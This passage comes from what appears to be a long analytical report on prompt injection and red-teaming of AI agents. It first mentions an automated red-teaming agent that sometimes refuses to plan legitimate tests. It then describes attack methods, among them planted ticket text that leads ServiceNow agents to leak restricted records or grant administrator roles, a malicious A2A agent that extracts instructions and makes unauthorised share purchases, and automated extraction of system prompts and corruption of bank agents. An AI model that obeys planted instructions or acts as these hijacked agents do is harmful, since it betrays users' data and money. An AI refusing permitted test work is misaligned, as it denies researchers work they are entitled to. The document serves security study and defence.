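The attacker only wrote a ticket and later read it, both of which the system allowed. Costello calls this second-order prompt injection, because the text sits in storage until someone else's agent reads it. It is also a relay attack, since the record-management agent had no contact with the ticket's author.

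With more complex instructions, Costello also got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. He doesn't say how many attempts any of these attacks took, so the attack success rate is unknown.

### Whose rights applied

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that an agent runs by default with the roles of whoever invoked it. If the agent calls another component, that component checks the identity the agent was using, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. The administrator's identity therefore passed from the categorising agent to the record-management agent. Each check correctly allowed an administrator to read the restricted ticket, but no check covered who had written the instructions.

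David C's rule, that a model's privileges should be cut to match the source of the text it is reading, would have prevented the leak. Once the categorising agent read the ticket, it would have had only the low-privilege user's rights, so neither it nor any agent it enlisted could have opened the restricted ticket. However, an agent with so few rights might also be unable to save the category it had chosen.

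Limiting the channel to the administrator didn't help. According to ServiceNow's documentation, an access list controls who can start an agent but doesn't limit what the agent can do afterwards. If only administrators can start it, every run has an administrator's rights.

A customer can instead give an agent a fixed identity of its own. This limits the damage if the identity has narrow rights. However, ServiceNow suggests this option for agents that need more rights than the people who use them. An agent set up that way could use its high privileges to follow planted instructions, even when a junior employee started it.

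### Settings that would stop the attack

The most direct safeguard is supervised mode, in which a person has to approve a tool's action before it happens. Costello says the attacks succeed only when the tools run without this approval, which adds a fourth condition to the three defaults. He doesn't say whether the record-management agent's tools ran without approval by default or because he set them up that way, so it is unclear whether a customer who changed nothing would have been exposed.

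The Hacker News also repeats advice to disable a system-wide setting that makes supervised tools run autonomously. According to both Costello and ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*, that setting is off by default, so the advice applies only to customers who have turned it on.

Approval works as a safeguard only if the approver notices something odd. An administrator who has asked for a ticket to be categorised would see a request to read a second ticket and change the first. The administrator might find this suspicious or might approve it as routine. Costello reports no trial with real administrators.

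Protection from separate teams doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. If the categorising agent's team contains no agent that can change records, the Orchestrator can't find one, whatever the ticket contains. Costello acknowledges that a hijacked agent could still misuse the tools within its own team. He later said in AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* that only putting a human in the loop would fix the problem, but by his earlier account separate teams would have blocked this chain.

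ServiceNow also has a filter for prompt injection, and Costello says it was on throughout his tests. In July 2025, ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* described a filter that detected and logged attacks, with blocking as an option. Costello doesn't say whether he had turned blocking on. His test shows that a customer could lose data with the filter on, but the filter may have detected the malicious ticket and logged it without blocking the attack.

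Costello's last recommendation is to monitor what agents do, and AppOmni sells a product for this, AgentGuard. The company announced AgentGuard together with the research and says in its press release that the product prevents prompt injection attacks on Now Assist agents. In his article, Costello doesn't report testing AgentGuard against the malicious ticket or give a false alarm rate. The evidence for the attack is stronger because ServiceNow, which had good reason to dispute it, confirmed that the agents behaved as he described.

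### A flaw or intended behaviour

Costello demonstrated the attack to ServiceNow's security team and sent them a draft of his article. They replied that the system was working as designed. ServiceNow then clarified its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents, crediting Costello and AppOmni. When AdExchanger interviewed him in early 2026, the feature was still on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to opt in.

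The two sides agree about what happened but disagree about who should make the connection between agents safe. Costello himself told The Hacker News that the behaviour wasn't a bug in the AI and was expected given the default options. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* promises that agents operate securely "within the boundaries you define", which leaves much of the work to the customer.

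ServiceNow treats some failures in its AI products as bugs. Costello also reported a flaw, nicknamed BodySnatcher, that let someone who hadn't logged in impersonate a user and act with that user's rights. According to AdExchanger, the attacker needed only the user's email address. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that on 30 October 2025 ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts. BodySnatcher made the software accept a false identity, so ServiceNow had a faulty check to repair, whereas in the ticket attack all the identities were genuine and each check worked as designed.

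Each component may therefore work as intended, but "intended" is a poor description of the result, because the agents helped a user get around the customer's existing rule that this user may not read that ticket. ServiceNow can reply that specialised agents are more useful if they can call on each other, but customers who wanted that could still have it if it were off by default.

Costello's work is also a rare outside test of these agents. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists his finding as risk research rather than an incident, and lists no third-party red teaming for ServiceNow.

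### What ServiceNow has changed

In December 2025, ServiceNow introduced role masking. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, anyone who sets up an agent must now specify which of the invoking user's roles it may use. This should prevent a planted instruction from making an agent grant the administrator role, as long as the agent's permitted roles don't let it grant roles. It might not prevent the ticket-copying attack, because the record-management agent needs to read and change tickets for its ordinary work.

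By March 2026, ServiceNow's instructions for its prompt injection filter listed blocking as the default, except for some skills, including those that customers build. But another ServiceNow page, *Now Assist Guardian*, updated the same day, still lists logging as the default and blocking as an option, so customers would have to check which default applies. That page also warns that the filter may miss some attacks.

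New ServiceNow systems also block all access to an agent until someone sets up an access list, but customers who upgrade have to opt in to this protection. It wouldn't have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator in it was allowed to use the agents. The company's kill switch for runaway agents wouldn't have stopped it either, because by default the switch only warns, and it looks for repeated activity on at least 25 records, while the attack needed only two tickets.

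The newest and most relevant change is AI Passport, a signed credential that sets out what an agent may do. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport, and limits on what they can do* (2026) reports its announcement in October. ServiceNow promises that authority will narrow each time one agent delegates to another. An agent enlisted to help categorise one ticket couldn't open an unrelated one if the limits depend on the task, but it still could if they depend only on the administrator's roles. ServiceNow offers the narrowing specifically for agents from other companies, and the announcement includes no test against planted instructions. None of these changes turns agent discovery off by default.

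### A malicious partner on Agent2Agent

The agents in Costello's test belonged to one customer, and none was malicious. But an agent may also have to work with one that a stranger controls. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for messages between agents, including agents from different organisations. A client agent works for the user and passes tasks to a remote agent. The two can exchange several messages about a task and remember the earlier ones.

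In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated how a malicious remote agent could abuse this memory. It built a financial assistant, which could see a user's investments and buy shares, and a research assistant that the attacker controlled. When the user asked for news about the AI market, the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which sent messages of its own before returning the news. Unit 42 calls this attack agent session smuggling.

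In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarification questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer, all part of an exchange the user hadn't asked for.

In the second demonstration, the research assistant sent extra instructions that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's consent. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew about the purchasing tool, perhaps from the first attack. The two demonstrations therefore work as a chained attack, in which the questions in the first prepare for the purchase in the second. The user received the market news both times. Unit 42 saw the intermediate messages through a developer's interface and expects that an ordinary chat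 window would hide them.

Unit 42 built both agents, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how a bank's real assistant would respond. It reports no success rate and had not seen criminals use the attack. It stresses that A2A itself contains no vulnerability and says that any protocol that retains earlier messages could carry the same attack, although the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

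It is also unclear how much the long conversation contributed. Unit 42 doesn't report a trial in which the research assistant put the purchase instruction straight into its final answer. If the financial assistant had obeyed that too, the second attack would be ordinary indirect prompt injection. The conversation matters more in the first attack, where each question could build on the last answer. Unit 42 says a malicious agent could adapt to its victim in this way, as Negev did when Ash refused to act on the constitution, but it describes no case in which the research assistant changed its approach after a refusal.

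### Defending an agent from its partner

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence, as long as the request for approval appears in a part of the application that no language model can alter. Human approval would probably have stopped the share purchase, but it would be less practical against the questions, because someone would have to approve every answer the financial assistant gave.

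Another proposal is to record the purpose of the user's request and end the session if the remote agent strays from it. If the user asked for news, buying shares is clearly outside that purpose. A question about which companies the user has invested in is harder to judge, because an honest agent might ask it in order to choose relevant stories.

Unit 42 also recommends that agents sign their AgentCards, in which they state who they are and what they can do. A signature prevents impersonation, but Unit 42 accepts that it can't stop a trusted agent from turning malicious. A signature also wouldn't make a malicious card safe to read. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a malicious agent that hides instructions in its own card, where the client agent's model reads them when deciding where to send a task.

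Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, and Unit 42's report says the company's customers are "better protected" with them. The report gives no results from testing any of these products against the two demonstrations.

### Discovery compared with conversation

Costello's attacker could not respond after writing the ticket and had to wait for someone with more rights to run an agent on it. Unit 42's attacker could respond at every turn, but first had to get the financial assistant to connect to a malicious agent. Putting agents in separate teams would have helped against Costello's attack by keeping the categorising agent away from the record-management agent. It would not have helped against Unit 42's, because the financial assistant had the purchasing tool itself.

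Both attacks used the permissions of someone who had made a harmless request, so David C's rule would have limited the damage in both. The financial assistant, for example, would have lost access to the purchasing tool while reading an outsider's messages.

Both attacks also let the agent finish its assigned task, so a tester who looked only at the final answer could easily miss them. Costello could see the leak by logging in as the low-privilege user, while Unit 42 had to read the messages between the agents.

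Once someone knows about the ticket attack, a program could easily test for it. The program could put a distinctive phrase in a restricted ticket, have an administrator's agent process a malicious ticket, and check whether the phrase appears where the low-privilege user can read it. A customer could run this test after every update. Testing for session smuggling takes more work, because the tester has to supply a remote agent that can keep up a plausible conversation and decide which of the victim's answers revealed too much.

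## People and programs attacking the same targets

None of the cases so far had people and a program attack the same agents under the same rules. Several studies since early 2025 come closer to this. They disagree about whether people or programs do better, partly because they test different groups of people and very different programs.

### Twelve defences and 500 contestants

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed set of known attacks or a weak automated attack. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used attackers that adapted to each defence, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

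The comparison between people and programs used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a single agent does office tasks with simulated tools such as email and a calendar. The attacker writes text that one of the tools returns to the agent. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out a planted task, such as emailing a stranger.

An automated search program used an attacker model and a judge model and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

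The table gives the share of scenarios in which AgentDojo's fixed attack and the search program succeeded against two of the models.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the prompt | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
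| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Even without a defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but the search program succeeded in three quarters of them. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have called the model secure.

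People broke no defence that had held out against the programs, so any advantage for people must lie in particular scenarios. The search program got past every defence in the table at least some of the time. It also succeeded in 96% of scenarios against an eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, a model that its developers had trained to resist injection. Nasr and colleagues attacked the other four defences only with programs, so those four provide no comparison.

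### The scenarios that only people broke

Human contestants and the search program attempted the same 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and, in most cases, a defence. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%, or about 20 of the 29. Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely entirely on automated methods to expose vulnerabilities.

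But the perfect score combines the attempts of hundreds of people, while the program's score comes from a single run. The researchers expect that several runs would have improved the program's result, because its performance varied a lot between runs. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it.

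The crowd may also have been less efficient than it looks. Nasr and colleagues report that people needed fewer queries than the search program, and that the best participant used as few as 50. However, they count a scenario as broken within a given query budget if any participant managed it, so the crowd as a whole may have sent thousands of messages. When the search program succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

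The financial costs are hard to compare. The contest offered $500 in prizes for each of its 40 challenges, but that figure excludes the organisers' work and the time of everyone who won nothing. The researchers call large-scale human testing expensive but don't say how much the program's runs cost.

Some of the rules made the contest harder for people. A contestant scored only if the agent finished both its user's task and the planted one, while the program needed only the planted one. The researchers counted only the planted task for both when comparing them. Contestants also earned more points for shorter attacks, so they spent some of their attempts shortening attacks that already worked.

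The contest's success rates by attempt are a poor measure of how well the defences work. With Spotlighting on, 43.7% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 28.8% without it. Spotlighting may have made the model more vulnerable, or contestants may have practised on one version and reused what they learnt on the other. In a travel task, GPT-5's rate was 0.0% both with and without a detector. If that task was among the 29, successes there must have been rare enough to round to 0.0%.

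The programs also depended on people. The researchers chose a method of attack for each defence and wrote the scoring rules. The search program succeeded against MELON on one model 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it full details of how MELON worked. Another program, which learnt by trial and reward, raised its score by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

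### A study in which automation did better

Six months earlier, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They work for Dreadnode, which runs a public training site called Crucible. In its challenges, users try to get a protected language model to do something forbidden, usually to reveal a secret string, by typing into a chat window or sending messages from a program. The study covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days.

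Mulla and colleagues found that users who relied on manual attempts eventually solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, while those who used any automation solved 69.5%. Overall, only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

The automated group was small, with 347 user-challenge pairs, about 5% of the total. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 pairs where they relied entirely on automation and 63.1% of the 187 where they mixed automated and manual sessions. The 69.5% figure combines the two, so a user who ran a script without success and then solved the challenge manually counts as a success for automation.

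Users chose their own method. Writing a script takes some skill and persistence, while the manual group included anyone who typed a few messages and left. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. Part of automation's lead may therefore come from the skill and persistence of the people who chose it, and part from the number of attempts. To separate these effects, Dreadnode would have needed to give similar users the same challenge and tell half of them not to use a program.

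The researchers also had to guess who was using a program. They labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and two language models to sort many of the rest. They acknowledge that they probably mistook some regular human typing for automation. Because session length was one of the criteria, the link between automation and persistence is partly a result of the labelling method.

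Mulla and colleagues worry about another selection effect, that people automate mainly when a challenge is hard. By itself, this should lower automation's average success. Automation also did better on 25 of the 30 challenges when each was compared separately, so people choosing easier challenges to automate can't explain its lead. The lead could still arise because the people who automated were more skilled or determined.

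The kind of challenge also mattered. Automation was most popular on a challenge called popcorn, where a chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table. About 85% of the 26 users automated their attacks, and half of those succeeded, while none of the purely manual users did. One automated session failed 613 times before it got the data, far more attempts than most people would make by hand. But only about four people tried popcorn purely by hand. The samples were just as small where manual users did better. For example, 41% of manual users solved a challenge called librarian, compared with 25% of automated users, but only about four people automated.

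Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. This doesn't show that people are faster on the same problem, because someone who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a script for it.

Most of the automation on Crucible presumably came from scripts that people wrote themselves. *AIRTBench* (2025) instead had AI agents attempt challenges from the same site on their own. Three models solved the turtle challenge, which 94% of human users had failed to solve. But none of the eleven models listed solved extractor2, which 99 of the 444 people who tried it had solved. As in the AgentDojo contest, people collectively had hundreds of chances, while most models had ten runs each.

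*AIRTBench* emphasises that agents solved in minutes what took people days or weeks. If it measures human times from first attempt to solution, as Mulla and colleagues do, those times include nights, weekends and other time away from the computer.

### Two large contests without an automated rival

The largest contests of this kind show what a large group of people can do and how much their results depend on how organisers count them, although no program competed against the participants.

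*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 models in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had listed.

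That is about 3% of attempts. The paper reports an average of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The higher rate for indirect injections is a concern for agents such as the furniture shop's intake agent.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them automatically, including on models that hadn't been in the contest. Models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after a single attack, and most failed in nearly all of them after ten attacks per scenario. Once people had invented the attacks, reusing them with a program took very little effort.

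A later Gray Swan contest concentrated on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants, competing for a $40,000 prize fund, made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply met further conditions, which nearly always included hiding what had happened.

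Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. The success rates were much higher when counted by scenario, with contestants breaking Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company that read only the 0.5% figure might not expect a patient attacker to succeed against Opus 4.5 in about a third of the scenarios tested.

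Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate as attempts increased. Contestants were still succeeding when the contest closed, so they would probably have broken more scenarios with more time.

A few skilled people had a large influence on these results. One participant submitted all 63 versions of an attack that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without this participant, the crowd might have seemed much less capable. The contestants' average performance is therefore of little use to a company hiring testers, and a program that beats the average could still miss attacks that the best contestants would find.

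Contests are a cheap way to collect human attacks. The prizes came to about $3 per successful attack in the first contest and less than $5 in the second. But a company testing its private system can't easily invite hundreds of strangers, and would have to pay a few professionals for their time.

### New attacks and repeated ones

CAISI also published a smaller test of its own in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 and updated that December. The target was an AgentDojo agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of the benchmark's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in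 the benchmark's other simulated environments.

The human testers' jump from 11% to 81% was measured against attacks written before this model existed. The search program made similar gains over a fixed attack in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, for example from 0% to 89% against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both results show that an attacker does much better by responding to the target, but not that the attacker has to be a person.

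In an experiment on one model, separate from the large contest with 13 models, CAISI tried attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. Repeating the same attacks was enough to raise the rate because a model can respond differently to the same text. Repetition is also the part of the work that is easiest to automate.

The average hid large differences between the five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, because a low success rate on the ransom task may matter more than a high one on the harmless email. The same applies to comparisons between people and programs, because an attacker with a higher overall success rate may have succeeded mostly on the harmless tasks.

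### A program trained to attack

The newest comparison reverses the result of the AgentDojo contest. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained specifically for prompt injection. It trained against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still completed their tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks.

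Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red finds more successful attacks than human red teamers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the comparison used indirect injections against GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios. OpenAI built both systems, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark a sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison with its own testers before anyone could be confident that GPT-Red outperforms human red teamers.

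The two results are still compatible, because the search program in the 2025 study relied on a general-purpose model that nobody had trained to attack, while GPT-Red's training took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Few organisations could afford that, as *Agent Against Agent* (2026) objects. The paper presents a cheaper automated attacker, PIMiner, and tests it on AgentDojo and on the scenarios from the contest with 13 models. If GPT-Red's lead holds up, people's advantage on this kind of target lasted only until someone spent enough on the program. That would support the weak sense of the claim about people and probes, in which the gap closes as the tools improve.

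A higher success rate can also come from a narrow set of attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) distinguishes an attacker's success rate from the number of different techniques it can make work, and says that most automated red teamers don't optimise for variety. Suppose a program breaks 30 scenarios with one trick and a person breaks 20 with ten. The program scores higher, but the system's owner could stop all 30 of its attacks by blocking one trick, and would learn much more from the person.

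### The attackers knew where to aim

Almost every target in these studies was a single model or agent, and the organisers told the attackers what to achieve and where to put their text. In the contest with 13 models, participants saw the agent's conversation so far, knew the exact action they had to make it take, and filled in one marked gap. Dziemian and colleagues note that real attackers would have to discover much of this for themselves. They also note that their design, which gave each attack a single turn, excludes attacks that escalate over several turns. The earlier Gray Swan contest allowed longer conversations, but also with only one agent at a time.

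The studies therefore measure how well people and programs word an attack once someone has decided where to attack. In the multi-agent cases, that decision was often harder than the wording. The false Chris succeeded by opening a new private channel with Ash, and the theft from Grok's wallet depended on noticing that another program treated Grok's posts as orders. No contestant in the studies had to find a second agent or work out which other agents it trusted. People might be much better at this than programs, or a program with the system's documentation might be better than people, but the studies did not test either possibility.

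Success is also harder to define with several agents. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes red teaming for still lacking a standard definition of success. AgentDojo can check automatically whether its one agent sent the forbidden email. The smear on Microsoft's platform would be harder to score automatically, because the harm lay in what dozens of agents came to repeat about another agent.

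The results apply most directly to the first hop of an attack. The furniture shop's intake agent is much like the agents in the contests, so the shop should expect that a persistent person or an adaptive program can eventually make it follow a planted instruction. The results apply less directly to later hops because the intake agent rewrites what it passes on. Wording that a search program has tuned to one model might not survive this, just as the self-copying messages on OpenClaw tended to fade when models changed their text. A plausible story, such as the onboarding buddy in Microsoft's proxy chain, can survive repeated rewording. That may give an advantage to attackers who use such stories, whether they are people or programs, but testing this would require at least two agents.

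## Automated attackers built for multi-agent systems

Most automated red-teaming tools still attack one model at a time. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers of Dreadnode, the company behind the study of Crucible users, built an agent that takes a goal in plain English, picks attacks from a catalogue, writes the code to run them and scores the responses. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a typical run, in which one operator used the agent to launch 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model from Meta, in about three hours without writing any code. The 68 goals ranged from ransomware to a biased job advertisement.

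Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, but this seems to count all 573 attacks that produced a "finding" of any severity. In their breakdown, the model complied fully in 401 attacks, complied partly in 20 and refused in 253. At least 152 of the findings therefore appear to be refusals, and 59.5% of attacks fully worked.

The catalogue includes attacks for multi-agent systems, such as posing as another agent's peer, but this run used none of them. Llama Scout answered messages with no other agents present.

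Dreadnode hasn't formally compared its agent with expert testers. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda gives his impression that skilled people still do better at long plans, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and new kinds of attack. He had little reason to understate what his own tool can do. He also says the agent sometimes refuses to plan a legitimate test because its underlying model considers the goal harmful.

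### Personas for the tester

Another way to widen an automated search is to have the program write as different people. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests from the viewpoint of an invented person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor.

A tester's persona helps to invent attacks, and the target may never see it, whereas persona manipulation works only if the target accepts a false identity or role. The two overlap when the rewritten request mentions the persona. For example, one successful request presented its writer as a worried stay-at-home mother who wanted to keep a gun despite legal restrictions.

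Across six models, an existing automated method succeeded in an average of 15.3% of attempts without personas. The rate rose to 25.7% with a persona who rewrites history and to 22.3% when the program generated its own expert personas. Two hand-written personas of ordinary users lowered the rate slightly. Personas of ordinary users that the program generated raised it only to 16.0%, but they produced the most varied requests.

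Deng and colleagues then gave an interactive version to 11 practitioners who test generative AI at work. Each spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using a menu of risks and attack styles, and thirty with personas they wrote themselves. Ten of the 11 wrote a persona about themselves. Participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content in the first person. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." All of them were surprised by what the program produced from their personas and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions.

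The practitioners all completed the sessions in the same order and had the most time with personas, so the study can't show that personas made them more successful. It suggests that a program can give a person new ideas, even when the person chooses which ones to pursue. All of this work tested single models, so neither the program nor the practitioners had to deal with one agent passing a request to another.

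### Reaching an agent behind a coordinator

In many multi-agent systems, an outsider can't write directly to the inner agents. A coordinator, like the furniture shop's intake agent, decides which agent receives a message and may rewrite it first. An attack therefore has to reach the right agent and still work after any rewriting. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReMAS, an automated attacker built for this problem. ReMAS is designed only to make a chosen inner agent reveal its system prompt.

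ReMAS uses two attacker models, which learn by trial and reward:

1. The first model rewrites a known attack so that it works on the inner agent. During training, its reward rises as the agent's reply gets closer, word for word, to the real system prompt. It also draws on a store of earlier rewrites that worked.
2. The second model wraps the attack in text meant for the coordinator. It earns nothing if the coordinator chooses the wrong agent. Otherwise, it earns more the less the coordinator changes the attack before forwarding it.

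Training ReMAS required access to the system's internal activity, because the reward depended on which agent the coordinator chose and what it forwarded. In the final test, ReMAS could only send a message and read the reply, although it had the name or function of the target agent.

Jia and colleagues compared ReMAS with three older methods on seven types of inner agent. PAIR and Tree of Attacks reached the right agent in 12% to 36% of attempts and extracted its prompt in 0% to 11%. AutoDAN-Turbo, which like ReMAS keeps a library of strategies, extracted the prompt in 14% to 28% of attempts. ReMAS reached the right agent in at least 98% of attempts and extracted its prompt in 62% to 89%.

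Poor routing explains only part of the older methods' failure. AutoDAN-Turbo reached the coding agent in 52% of attempts but extracted its prompt in only 16%, so most of the attacks that arrived still failed. The coordinator may have rewritten them, or the coding agent may have refused. Results for the older methods on the same agents without a coordinator would help separate these explanations, but the main comparison does not include them. AutoDAN-Turbo did relatively well in two other arrangements without a coordinator, which fits the view of Jia and colleagues that attacks designed for single agents become much less effective when they pass through another agent.

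ReMAS also shows that carefully tuned wording can survive being passed from one agent to another, at least when the attacker has trained for it. The attack still worked when the researchers replaced the model behind the agents, with average success rates between 48% and 64% on four other models. But these were all small open models, and the researchers had built the systems themselves. Microsoft's proxy chain, by contrast, didn't depend on Alice's wording.

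A system prompt is also a convenient target for an automated attacker, because the trainer has the correct text and can measure how much of it the agent revealed. Training ReMAS to cause an improper refund would require a different reward, perhaps one that gives partial credit when the records agent confirms a false order.

### Choosing which agents to corrupt

ReMAS targets one inner agent at a time, but some harmful actions need approval from several agents, so an attacker has to know which approvals matter most. *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. Here the result is the attack success rate, and an agent's Shapley value is how much corrupting that agent raises the rate, averaged over every order in which an attacker could corrupt the agents.

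Suppose a bank has one agent that checks a customer's identity and another that checks the device. Fraud never succeeds if neither agent is corrupted. It succeeds 10% of the time if the attacker corrupts only the identity agent, 20% if only the device agent, and 90% if both. The identity agent adds 10 percentage points if it is corrupted first and 70 if it is corrupted second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 40. The device agent's value is 50. A second measure, the interaction index, is how much more the attacker gains from corrupting both agents than from the sum of corrupting each alone. Here it is 90 − 10 − 20, or 60 points.

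MASTRIKE estimates both measures on sample tasks, gives more weight to tasks that resemble the new one, and chooses the group of agents with the highest total. An attacker model then writes coordinated manipulations for the whole group, and a judge model decides whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the attacker model uses the judge's feedback to identify what blocked the attack, then tries again.

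One successful attack on a simulated bank used a request to reset a customer's password to one the attacker had chosen. MASTRIKE had corrupted the two agents that checked identity and the device. A third, uncorrupted agent flagged the unfamiliar device and internet address, but the system reset the password anyway. The corrupted agents confirmed each other's accounts, much as Microsoft's false auditors did, but they were the bank's own agents.

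MASTRIKE's attacks succeeded 61.8% of the time with two corrupted agents when all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The same attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time when replayed on GPT-5.5 and 51.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only a few agents had much influence on each task. Two influential agents didn't always make a strong pair, so a tester who picked the top two might have missed a better combination.

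The rates were lowest in the simulated customer-management system, at 25% to 35% on Opus 4.7. Some attacks there may have failed because the agents couldn't carry out the tasks, rather than because the safeguards were better. With Opus 4.7, the system completed none of the ordinary tasks in one category, managing sales deals.

These results assume an unusually powerful attacker, who knows every agent's role and connections, reads their messages and can change what two of them do. But the attacker can't access the models' internal parameters or corrupt the agent that carries out the harmful action. An outsider would first have to gain control of the two agents. MASTRIKE shows a system's owner which agents would do the most damage if corrupted, but not how hard they would be to corrupt.

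Xu and colleagues also tested Agent-in-the-Middle, a 2025 method by He and colleagues that intercepts messages between agents and uses a model to improve its manipulations after each failure. It scored 0% on all three models. The comparison was hard for this method because Xu and colleagues had designed their tasks to require several corrupted agents to work together.

Agent-in-the-Middle's zero success rates on GPT-5.5 and Gemini also add little evidence beyond its zero on Opus 4.7. The researchers developed its attacks against Opus 4.7, where none worked, and then replayed them on the other two models. They tested MASTRIKE the same way, but it had working attacks to replay. Three simpler methods, which they ran directly on Gemini, succeeded 14% to 19% of the time. Agent-in-the-Middle might have done better if it had been able to adapt to Gemini.

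### A program that invents the situation

MASTRIKE starts with a harmful action a person has chosen. In *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025), a program also invents the situation in which agents might cause harm. The simulated society has 100 agents with specialties such as finance, food and science. In each round, the program picks one or more at random, and a model writes a challenging scenario that suits their tools. Another model decides whose turn it is and what each agent believes or feels. Judge models score every agent from −2 for catastrophic harm to 2 for very helpful behaviour, and the scenario writer uses the results to look for weaknesses in later rounds.

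In every setup, scenarios with several agents exposed a failure more often than those with one agent. The share of scenarios with at least one unsafe agent ranged from 7% to 96%, depending on the models and the method of writing scenarios. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

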